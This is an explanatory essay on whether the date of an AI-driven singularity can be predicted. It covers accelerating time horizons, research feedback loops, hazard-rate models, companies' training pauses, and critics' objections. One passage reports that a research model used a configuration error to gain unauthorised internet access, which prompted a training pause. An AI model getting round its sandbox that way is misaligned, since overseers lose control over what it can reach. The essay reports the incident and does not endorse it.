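*The AI explosion might never happen* summarizes an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Even if we knew the exact day AI reached the 20% mark, the 80% interval for the date it could automate all cognitive tasks would be almost twelve years wide.

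### Time horizons that speed up

In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last. If so, and if research effort stays constant, each doubling takes less time, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date (a pole) even if AI does none of the research. AI that speeds up research would make that date earlier.

Suppose the current doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The pole, the point at which growth becomes infinite, is then 40 months away. If each doubling takes 5% less time, the pole is 80 months away.

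The present time horizon doesn't appear in this calculation. Models that could handle only one-minute tasks would have the same pole, 40 months away, as models that could handle week-long tasks. The present horizon matters only if the forecaster picks a finite threshold, and even then it matters less than under exponential growth. With the 10% reduction, a horizon of 16 hours reaches one working month after 12 months, and a horizon of one hour reaches it after 22. With a constant doubling time of four months, the gap would be 16 months instead of ten. A forecast of this kind therefore depends mostly on the assumed reduction, though it can look as if it rests on METR's measurements of what models can do.

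Kwa's argument about infinite time horizons, which steady doubling never reaches, is a good reason to expect r to fall below 1 eventually. But a forecaster can't use it to work out when that will happen or how far r will fall, and, as METR pointed out, there is little data to go on.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems, which speeds up the work. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that a system able to do so isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

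The measurements of this speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a self-assessed gain of roughly four times.
- Favaro and Clark found that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

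Cunningham and colleagues find that the self-reported gains are clearly trending upward, but that their sizes are hard to interpret. Lines of code are an especially poor measure of research speed, since an engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but they often fail at complex debugging.

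To judge whether the loop can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, raises research productivity. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which is about 6.5. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so each point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but is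 getting stronger.

The 15% depends heavily on the growth rates used to calculate the first number. The table shows how it changes with other figures that Cunningham and colleagues report. The last row also assumes that running AI models for research takes up 5% of research spending.

| Assumption | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and research effort both triple every year | 15% |
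| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% |
| Use of AI models for research grows 100-fold in six months | 21% |

The tenfold figure is one estimate of progress across all stages of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only the first stage of training. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort still triples every year, the 9% is already enough. The last row reflects an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing that fast, each unit of it achieves less than the 15% figure assumes, so AI would have to help more.

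In a July note on an earlier version of the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors called their calibration "very loose". They thought the most uncertain link was the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The September estimate is evidence that a runaway loop had not already begun, but it is too rough to show how far off one is.

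Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking the product over time and extrapolating to the date when it might cross 1. That date would be useful, but at the crossing r is exactly 1 and the pole is still infinitely far away. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles in 7.6 months. Starting from a doubling of that length, the pole is 63 years away when r has fallen to 0.99, 12.6 years away at 0.95 and 15 months away at 0.5. A forecaster who knew the day of the crossing would still have to predict how fast r would fall afterwards, and whether a shortage of computers or data would push it back above 1.

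## Can a date be given if the trigger is a breakthrough or a decision?

In May 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect for data communications equipment, predicted that the singularity would come within a decade. He repeated the prediction five years later in a message titled *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (Clemmensen, 2001), where he also recalled having said that people should disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance. By that rule, his readers should have ignored the 2006 date until 2005. In January 2002 he admitted that the date was "arbitrary", but still thought the guess "not completely ridiculous".

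He had not calculated the date from anything. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), a paper from a month before the prediction, describes how a singularity might start but gives no year. It lists several technologies that could each be enough: machines that build other machines atom by atom, genetic engineering, implants that link brains to computers, and AI. Clemmensen thought the most likely route was a partnership between networked computers and one or more people. He thought the hardware was probably good enough already, but the software was missing. Once the partnership existed, it would need only hours to make full use of every computer it could reach. It might also stay hidden at first, in which case people would not know the date even after it had passed.

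In his 2002 message, Clemmensen contrasted two models of how the singularity might arrive. In the first, exponential change drives the singularity, and most people don't notice it coming until it is very close. For example, a driver that doubles every 18 months is at a thousandth of its threshold 15 years before the singularity and only half of it 18 months before. Someone who had measured the driver and knew the threshold could still work out the date.

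He called the second model a "phase change". In this model, computing power is already sufficient and only one breakthrough is missing, so an individual or a small group could start the singularity without warning. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a speck of dust or a knock makes it freeze, so we can tell from its temperature that it could freeze, but not when.

The second model doesn't require hardware to stop improving. In 1998 Clemmensen called Moore's law a robust trend and could see how it might continue for another 20 years, although he said nobody could assume it had any predictive power. He expected a surprise in software. Developers' productivity was "horrible", he wrote, so a breakthrough was "not unreasonable".

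### Many possible breakthroughs

Vinge also thought that several different developments could start a singularity. In a September 1998 debate on the Extropians' mailing list (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he recalled four from his 1993 essay: AI, the amplification of human intelligence, growth out of the Internet, and biology. He said that some of them, such as advances in biotechnology, might be only indirectly connected with Moore's law, and that amplified intelligence could "sneak up on us" from research that didn't seem relevant.

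He then ranked the possibilities as he would bet on them at 10:58:51 on 15 September. He put a very abrupt takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no singularity at all second, on the grounds that people would never learn to manage complex software. Amplified intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into one vast organism. Someone in the audience at a 1982 conference had told Vinge that this version happened centuries ago. Hanson objected within the hour that such a broad concept was hard to analyse.

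Vinge was confident that the event would occur partly because there were several possible means. But a forecaster who uses computing power to date one of them learns little about the others, and any of those could come first.

Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1997. When Clemmensen placed him in the "any day now" camp, Yudkowsky answered that he meant this "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought nanotechnology might be one breakthrough away, and that the Internet was already powerful enough to "wake up" if someone knew how to program it. He also thought that, for all anyone knew at the time, the singularity could have begun when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules.

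Yudkowsky still named 2008 as the most probable year, using what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". Between 1980 and 1995, by his reckoning, the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. In 1995 it was 25 years away. With time passing and the date also moving closer, the gap was shrinking by two years a year, so it would close after twelve and a half years. This calculation is based on other people's forecasts, and a shift in those forecasts doesn't make a breakthrough more likely on any particular day.

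### A constant hazard rate

In the simplest model of a breakthrough, the hazard rate, h (its chance per unit of time while it has not yet happened), never changes. The chance that nothing has happened after t years is then

e^(−ht)

and the average wait is 1/h. If the average wait is ten years, h is 0.1 per year. There is a 5% chance that the event comes within about six months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 30 years. The 90% interval therefore runs from six months to 30 years, and the event is as likely as not to come within 6.9 years.

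The event has about a 0.2% chance of happening in any given week, if it has not happened already. Seen from today, later weeks are slightly less likely, because the event may happen before then. The best single guess is therefore always "this week", and it is wrong more than 99% of the time. For this week to have a 90% chance, the average wait would have to be about three days.

With a constant hazard, waiting doesn't narrow the forecast either. If five years pass without a breakthrough, the 90% interval still runs from six months to 30 years, counted from the new date. A forecast based on a trend usually improves as the threshold gets closer, but with a constant hazard there is no progress toward the event to measure. Better data on the hazard rate wouldn't make it possible to predict the date to within days. Physicists know the decay rates of many radioactive atoms very accurately and still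 can't predict when a particular atom will decay.

If the forecaster isn't sure of the rate, waiting can make the forecast less definite. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be five years or fifty. After ten years without a breakthrough, the chance that the average is five years has fallen from 50% to 14%, and the expected further wait has risen from 27.5 years to about 44.

The same arithmetic can be used to judge Clemmensen's prediction. He attached no probability to it, but suppose he was 90% sure in 1996 that a breakthrough would come within ten years. At a constant hazard, that implies an average wait of 4.3 years and a one in a thousand chance of no breakthrough in 30 years. If he had expected an average wait of ten years, that chance would be 5%. The missed date is therefore strong evidence against the first estimate, and weaker evidence against the second. It doesn't show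 that the phase-change model is wrong, because the hazard could be lower than either estimate implies.

Vinge's argument from several mechanisms also works with hazard rates, which add up when the mechanisms are independent. Four mechanisms with an average wait of 40 years each would together produce a singularity after ten years on average. Each alone has a 53% chance of succeeding within 30 years, but the chance that at least one does is 95%. More mechanisms therefore make a singularity more likely by any given date and shorten the average wait. They don't make the forecast more precise relative to that wait, since the late end of the 90% interval is still 58 times as far away as the early end.

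### When the hazard rises

Clemmensen wrote that as computing resources improve, the breakthrough needed to start the singularity gets smaller. Smaller breakthroughs are presumably easier to make, so on his account the hazard should rise over time rather than stay constant.

Suppose it starts at h₀ and doubles every D years. The chance that nothing has happened after t years is then e^(−H), where

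H = h₀D(2^(t/D) − 1) / ln 2

The table shows how this changes the forecast. In every row, the starting hazard is set so that the event has a 50% chance of happening within 6.9 years, as in the constant-hazard case.

| Hazard rate | 90% interval | Chance of the likeliest week |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 months to 30 years | 0.2% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 10 months to 15 years | 0.15% |
| Doubles every 2 years | 1.6 to 10.9 years | 0.3% |
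| Doubles every year | 3.3 to 9.0 years | 0.5% |
| Doubles every 3 months | 6.0 to 7.5 years | 2% |

A rising hazard (the chance per unit of time that the breakthrough happens, if it hasn't already) makes both an immediate breakthrough and a very long wait less likely, so the interval narrows from both ends. If the hazard doubles at a steady rate and the event is still many doublings away, the 90% interval is about 5.9 doubling times wide, however distant the event is. To shrink the interval to one week, the hazard would have to double about every 29 hours.

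When the hazard rises, waiting also narrows the interval. In the row where the hazard doubles every year, the 90% interval after seven years without a breakthrough runs from five weeks to 2.3 years ahead. That is much narrower than the original interval of almost six years, but still far too wide to identify the week.

The hazard could also jump. Yudkowsky expected several years to pass before "Big Money" went into developing the singularity. After that, he gave two-to-one odds that either the singularity or the destruction of the world would follow within two years. If the hazard is constant during those two years, his odds imply about a 1% chance each week, five times the chance if the average wait were ten years. On this account, investors could change the forecast within a day, but forecasters still couldn't predict the breakthrough even to within months.

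To use a rising hazard, a forecaster has to say what makes it rise and how fast. A forecaster who says computing power is again assuming a driver, this time for the probability of the event instead of the event itself. This assumption is harder to test, because people can measure computing power every month but can't measure how the chance of a singularity depends on it.

### Launches and schedules

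A decision can have an exact date. Suppose the singularity begins when a company lets a new model work on its successor. The company could schedule this for ten o'clock on a Tuesday and keep to the schedule, so its staff would know the exact time in advance. But they would know it only once the model was nearly ready, and outsiders might not know it at all.

Even the staff would know only the date the attempt begins. Lenat knew when he first ran EURISKO, but no singularity followed. The launch date is the date of the singularity only if the system works as the forecaster assumes, and whether it does may depend on a breakthrough.

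AI companies changed their schedules repeatedly in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks in August. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, after internal safety tests.

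OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the Internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. If the restart had been the trigger, the public would have learned its date 22 days late.

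Anthropic made a longer change in the autumn, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement made on 30 November by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. Even the people who set the January date therefore can't be certain of it.

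Outsiders have very little to check Anthropic's claimed delay against. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog is sarcastic about Anthropic's motives, but it accepts that there was probably a delay, because the company had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back another model, Mythos, from February to June, which he wrote about publicly only in October.

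### How far do such decisions move the date?

Delaying a training run by six weeks may delay the singularity by less than that, because researchers can keep working in the meantime and start the run with better methods. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected this to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

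Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These statements are compatible because Amodei was comparing the delay with a company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when a level of capability would arrive. If Lifland's estimate is right, this decision alone would take up most or all of a three-day tolerance.

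Other decisions would have larger effects. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days for all leading companies. Such a wait directly delays the feedback loop each time. Lifland's median estimate is that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

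The largest shift under discussion is in Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to improve alignment. He did not mean halting all training. A one-year delay is more than a hundred times as long as a three-day tolerance.

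How far one company's delay moves the date also depends on its rivals. Unless they slow down too, the delay can move the date by no more than the company's lead. Suppose the company would start the singularity on 1 March and its closest rival on 1 June. If the company waits six weeks, the singularity comes in mid-April. If it waits six months, the rival starts it on 1 June, so the date moves by only three months.

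Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, American companies acting alone could gain at most about a year, and gaining two years would require China's cooperation. His September essay includes global coordination as its third step. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an international agreement. The date would then depend on negotiations between governments, which have no doubling time to extrapolate from.

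A curve fitted to past models can't predict when the next delay will begin or how long it will last. If it uses release dates, it already includes the average effect of earlier delays, such as the four-month delay for Mythos. Even afterwards, a six-week pause could be hard to find in the data, because METR's range for a single model can cover several months of progress.

A decision could also remove the date. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. If governments enforced a limit below the level at which a singularity begins, the chance of a singularity by that route would be zero while the limit held.

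Forecasts can influence these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because people's actions can change the risk. One of his two reasons for slowing down in September was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The sooner a trend seems to reach a dangerous threshold, the more reason companies and governments have to delay it, so a forecaster who publishes a date may help make that date wrong. Von Foerster and his colleagues hoped that publishing their date would have this effect.

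## Why do critics reject precise dates, and what is the reply?

Most critics object to precise dates without claiming that a singularity is impossible. Some say that nobody has defined the event well enough to date it, or that nobody knows what it requires. Others think people can predict what will happen better than when, or distrust new dates because so many earlier ones were wrong. A different group expects growth to level off before a singularity, in which case there would be no date to predict.

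### An event without a definition

In September 1998, during the debate over Vinge's ideas on the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it (reprinted in Finney and colleagues). He was answering John Clark, who had said that nanotechnology or perhaps quantum computers could also lead to the singularity, and that only one route had to work. Hanson thought discussions kept breaking up into lists of possibilities, and that no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress.

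Hanson had tried to solve this by keeping everyone to Vinge's version. In his reply, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would lead to kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that superhumans would bring big changes. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but they weren't part of his definition and he wasn't willing to defend them.

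Damien Sullivan argued in the same debate that the singularity had already happened or was under way. People in companies work together to produce things that no one person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747, and he credited language, money, writing and law with making this cooperation possible. By his definition, the singularity began centuries ago, so forecasters are wrong to look for a future date.

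The disagreement continues. On 25 July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that we were now in the singularity. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said no, because AI can't yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. *Making AI Inevitable* examines a similar dispute, over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, would transform society. It finds that people disagree less about the technology itself than about the philosophical question of how technology has changed the world and will change it. If so, better measurements of AI may not bring them much closer to agreement.

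The obvious reply is to choose one event and define it. A week after his complaint, Hanson examined Yudkowsky's case, which named a driver, a growth rate and a date for human-equivalent computers. This gave Hanson something definite to criticise, and he called the case the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

The lack of a definition is a decisive objection to any date for "the singularity" in general, but only a weak objection to a date for a specific event, such as the first time an AI system designs its successor unaided. A forecaster who dates such an event still has to explain why the rest of the singularity would follow.

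### Unknown requirements

People can define a goal perfectly and still have no idea how long it will take to reach. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, described this as normal in his own field, theoretical computer science, where researchers can state a problem exactly and know what would count as a solution without having any idea how to find one. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for centuries even the best of them could not usefully estimate how far away the proof was. Aaronson thought human-level AI was in the same position, and that people would have to answer much easier questions first.

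Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, but they didn't think anyone could predict the year. One of their arguments uses a toy model in which a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives, and we don't know how the coin is weighted. By 2012, 56 years had passed since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a research field. The table shows how likely 56 failures in a row would be for different weightings of the coin.

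| Chance of AI each year | Average wait | Chance of 56 years without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 years | 57% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% |

The failures are strong evidence against the first coin but barely help us choose between the other two. The model is also deliberately crude. It treats every year without human-level AI as the same kind of failure, so none of the progress since 2012 would change its estimate. To include that progress, a forecaster would have to say how much of the work it completed, which requires knowing what human-level AI requires.

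Nielsen dealt with the same ignorance by giving each step towards a singularity a range of probabilities. He thought justifying a probability as low as 1% for human-level AI within a century would require a deep insight into human thought that nobody yet had. A reader worried that this approach would give a substantial probability to any claim we know little about, even that there are teacups in space. Nielsen answered that we can be very confident no teapot is orbiting Saturn, because few spacecraft have gone there and engineers control their weight too closely for anyone to sneak a teapot aboard. We have no comparable knowledge about AI. Another reader, who worked on AGI, thought Nielsen was still too confident, and that the real range might be 0.0001% to 99% once the uncertainty in his inputs was included.

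A forecaster can reply that a rough estimate of a threshold is often good enough, since a tenfold error moves the date by only a few doubling times. This works if the missing requirement is a quantity, such as computing power, but not if it is an idea nobody has had yet, because then there is no quantity to estimate. In either case, the objection still holds against a date precise to within days.

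Aaronson's argument doesn't show that human-level AI is far away, although he went on to guess that it would take many more centuries or millennia. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult and distant. Michael Vassar added that he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Both criticisms are fair, since not knowing how much work remains is no reason to think it will take a thousand years.

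### Knowing what will happen but not when

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that outsiders shouldn't expect a clear warning of a breakthrough, because even the people closest to it can be badly wrong about it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in the building knows that it is socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent signal for AGI, and concluded that people who waited for one before preparing would wait too long.

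He had made a similar point to Aaronson. He said that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years off and when they were five years off. If that is right, we learn almost nothing from hearing that a technology "looks fifty years away", because people would say so in either case.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the contrast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. It is easy to predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but impossible to predict where each of its molecules will go. They think it is relatively easy to foresee that people will eventually build something the laws of physics allow, as happened with aircraft and Moon rockets, but much harder to foresee when. Their warning about superintelligence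 therefore doesn't depend on a date.

Wright and Fermi may not be typical, however, because people remember their forecasts for being so wrong. Other forecasts of timing have come true. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The engineers knew roughly what they had to build, and the government paid for it until they finished. Timing seems to be predictable when people know the requirements and commit to meeting them, though even Kennedy specified only the decade.

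The "easy" half of the argument also needs more support than it usually gets. Physics allows fusion power stations, and engineers have expected them for about seventy years. They may still be built, but a prediction with no deadline can't fail, so the fact that it hasn't been proved wrong isn't evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a more complicated prediction than that flying machines would be built, because they predict both that superintelligence will arrive and what it will do.

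Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes three claims common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly lead to systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A reader can accept all three directions and still doubt "soon", "quickly" and "shortly", the words on which a date depends.

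### The record of past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala reduced to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as current ones, so the newer forecasters had no obvious advantage over the older ones.

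If forecasters always say "about 20 years", the predicted date moves a year later every year. The economist John Quiggin jokes in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) that superhuman AI is 20 years away, like fusion power.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which many people took to mean that expertise was worthless here. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and the data didn't classify anyone as an expert. The error doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

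Kevin Kelly suggested an explanation for the dates: people place the singularity just within their own lifetimes. He reported that Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had noticed her colleagues predicting a singularity that would let them upload their minds to computers just before they could expect to die. Kelly published a list of forecasters and their dates as support.

A critic who checked the list found its data terrible. The list gave Bostrom's prediction as 2004, although he had spread his probability over the whole 21st century and beyond. It gave Yudkowsky's as 2005, the early end of a range running to 2020. It gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500 years". It left out Turing and Good. People who expected AI to take more than a century were also less likely to be included, because they were less likely to talk about it.

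Even the listed dates fit Kelly's idea badly. Minsky was born in 1927 and would have been 143 in 2070. Yudkowsky would have been about 41 in 2020, nowhere near the end of his expected life. Testing the idea properly requires comparing forecasters of different ages. If everyone says "20 years", a 60-year-old's date falls near the end of life and a 30-year-old's falls at age 50. If people instead choose dates by how long they hope to live, the 30-year-old should give a much later date. Armstrong and Sotala looked for a cluster of predictions just before the forecasters' expected deaths and didn't find one.

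It can be hard even to agree on how accurate Kurzweil's past predictions were. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. Many of his predictions were about how widely people would use a technology, and judges can disagree about whether that has happened, depending on how strict they are.

Forecasters' poor record is a good reason to distrust a new date produced by an old method. It is weaker evidence that forecasters are too optimistic, because only dates that were too early can have failed so far. Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia may be just as wrong as the predictions for 2005, but it can't fail until human-level AI arrives. Testing whether forecasters lean towards early dates would require scoring the late forecasts too, which nobody can do yet.

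### Limits to growth

Vague definitions, unknown requirements, unpredictable breakthroughs and the bad record of past forecasts are all reasons to forecast a wider range of dates, but someone who accepts all these criticisms could still think the singularity might come next year. An argument that growth will stop is different because, if correct, it could mean that the singularity never comes.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital currencies, argued from physics that every growth curve that looks exponential must bend into something like an S-curve, as Modis also expected. The number of particles within our reach limits how much information we can process. Nothing travels faster than light, so that number can grow at most with the cube of time, and any exponential curve eventually overtakes a cubic one.

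But the physical limit is very high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers weigh hundreds of tonnes and perform about 10^18. Closing that gap would take about 109 doublings, or more than 160 years at 18 months each. Physics rules out an infinite quantity, and so a literal pole, but not the thresholds that forecasters have used, such as Yudkowsky's 10^17 operations per second for a human brain.

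Szabo also doubted that general intelligence exists. Computers have taken over human skills one at a time, including arithmetic, accounting and typesetting, and each skill had its own period of rapid growth. He expected specialised machines to beat a general one easily in an economy built on specialisation. Hanson raises a related doubt in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, where he compares an AI industry that excels mainly at mathematics and coding with a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice. The country wouldn't get rich, because the world buys little such advice. He sees little sign that AI is improving most other jobs.

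In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin took Moore's law seriously and considered two ways people might use the extra computing. A doubling every two years makes computing about a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. If people still use computers mostly for the same things, computing becomes almost free and stops adding to economic growth. If digital methods spread to more and more of the economy, each part they reach starts to improve as fast as computers do. This had happened in communications, where Quiggin put technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and then at 70% a year from around 1990.

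Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly people's use of computing responds to its price. When the price halves, total spending on computing changes by a factor of

2^(elasticity − 1)

At an elasticity of exactly 1, people buy twice as much computing when its price halves, so spending on it stays the same. As the price falls, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Quiggin called this a "knife-edge" because only a value very close to 1 would keep economic growth at its familiar 3% or so a year.

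The same formula shows how sensitive a predicted date is to its assumptions. The table shows how long computing would take to reach half of the economy if it starts at 5%, its price halves every two years and spending on everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity | Time to half of the economy | Change if elasticity is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 years | 4 months sooner |
| 1.2 | 42 years | 2 years sooner |
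| 1.1 | 85 years | 8 years sooner |
| 1.05 | 170 years | 28 years sooner |
| 1 | never | – |

In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was a bit above 1, "but not a lot". The predicted date is most sensitive to the elasticity in that range, and economists can't measure an elasticity for the whole economy to two decimal places.

Quiggin also suggested that it might stay near 1 because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. He called such problems "polynomial", but a reader pointed out that this was wrong. If the computing a problem needs grows with the cube of its size, which is polynomial growth, a thousandfold increase in computing lets people solve problems ten times as large, and progress remains exponential. If the computing needed instead doubles with each extra unit of size, the same increase adds only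 about ten units. Quiggin admitted the mistake. His suggestion still works, but only if most useful problems are of the second kind.

One reader of an earlier version, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), raised a more practical limit. This reader had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years and said the work got twice as fast about every decade, not every two years, because memory and disks lagged behind processors. Another reader thought molecular-scale laboratory components could keep Moore's law going for a few more decades.

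Forecasts that a trend will end can be as unreliable as forecasts that it will continue. Quiggin noted in his review that people had often predicted the end of Moore's law, and that industry plans in 2005 covered perhaps another 100-fold increase in computing power. A typical chip then had hundreds of millions of transistors. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor, made of two joined pieces of silicon, has 208 billion, more than 200 times as many.

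Quiggin never ruled out very fast growth. When Quiggin (2026) reposted the review on 29 November, again titled *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the argument to the current AI boom. In his view, AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but most of the money invested in data centres will be lost if AI transforms only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

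*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes the latest evidence about AI research, which is mixed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR studied unpublished data from Anthropic and found that progress there had sped up in late 2025. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The essay warns that METR's report uses the company's internal measure of capability and that outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Hanson questions the gains and mentions other possible explanations, including a one-time jump and saturated benchmarks.

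Limits rule out a singularity only if they lie below the threshold for one. Szabo's physical limit is too high for that. An economic limit could be low enough, but nobody knows where it is. The argument from limits is therefore a reason to assign some probability to a singularity never happening, but it doesn't justify certainty.

### What dated forecasts are good for

A forecast with a date can be shown to be wrong, which is an advantage over a prediction that a singularity will happen "eventually". In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass their version of the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a computer must hold conversations in which judges can't reliably tell it from a person. Passing wouldn't be a singularity, but Kurzweil's forecast requires it, and the bet has rules for deciding whether it has happened.

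Others can also check a forecaster's interim predictions. Kurzweil expected technological change to speed up economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* finds no obvious increase in US growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The foundation treats Kurzweil's discussion of this "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book as essentially a concession. The growth record doesn't refute his date of 2045, but it counts against the gradual path he expected to lead there.

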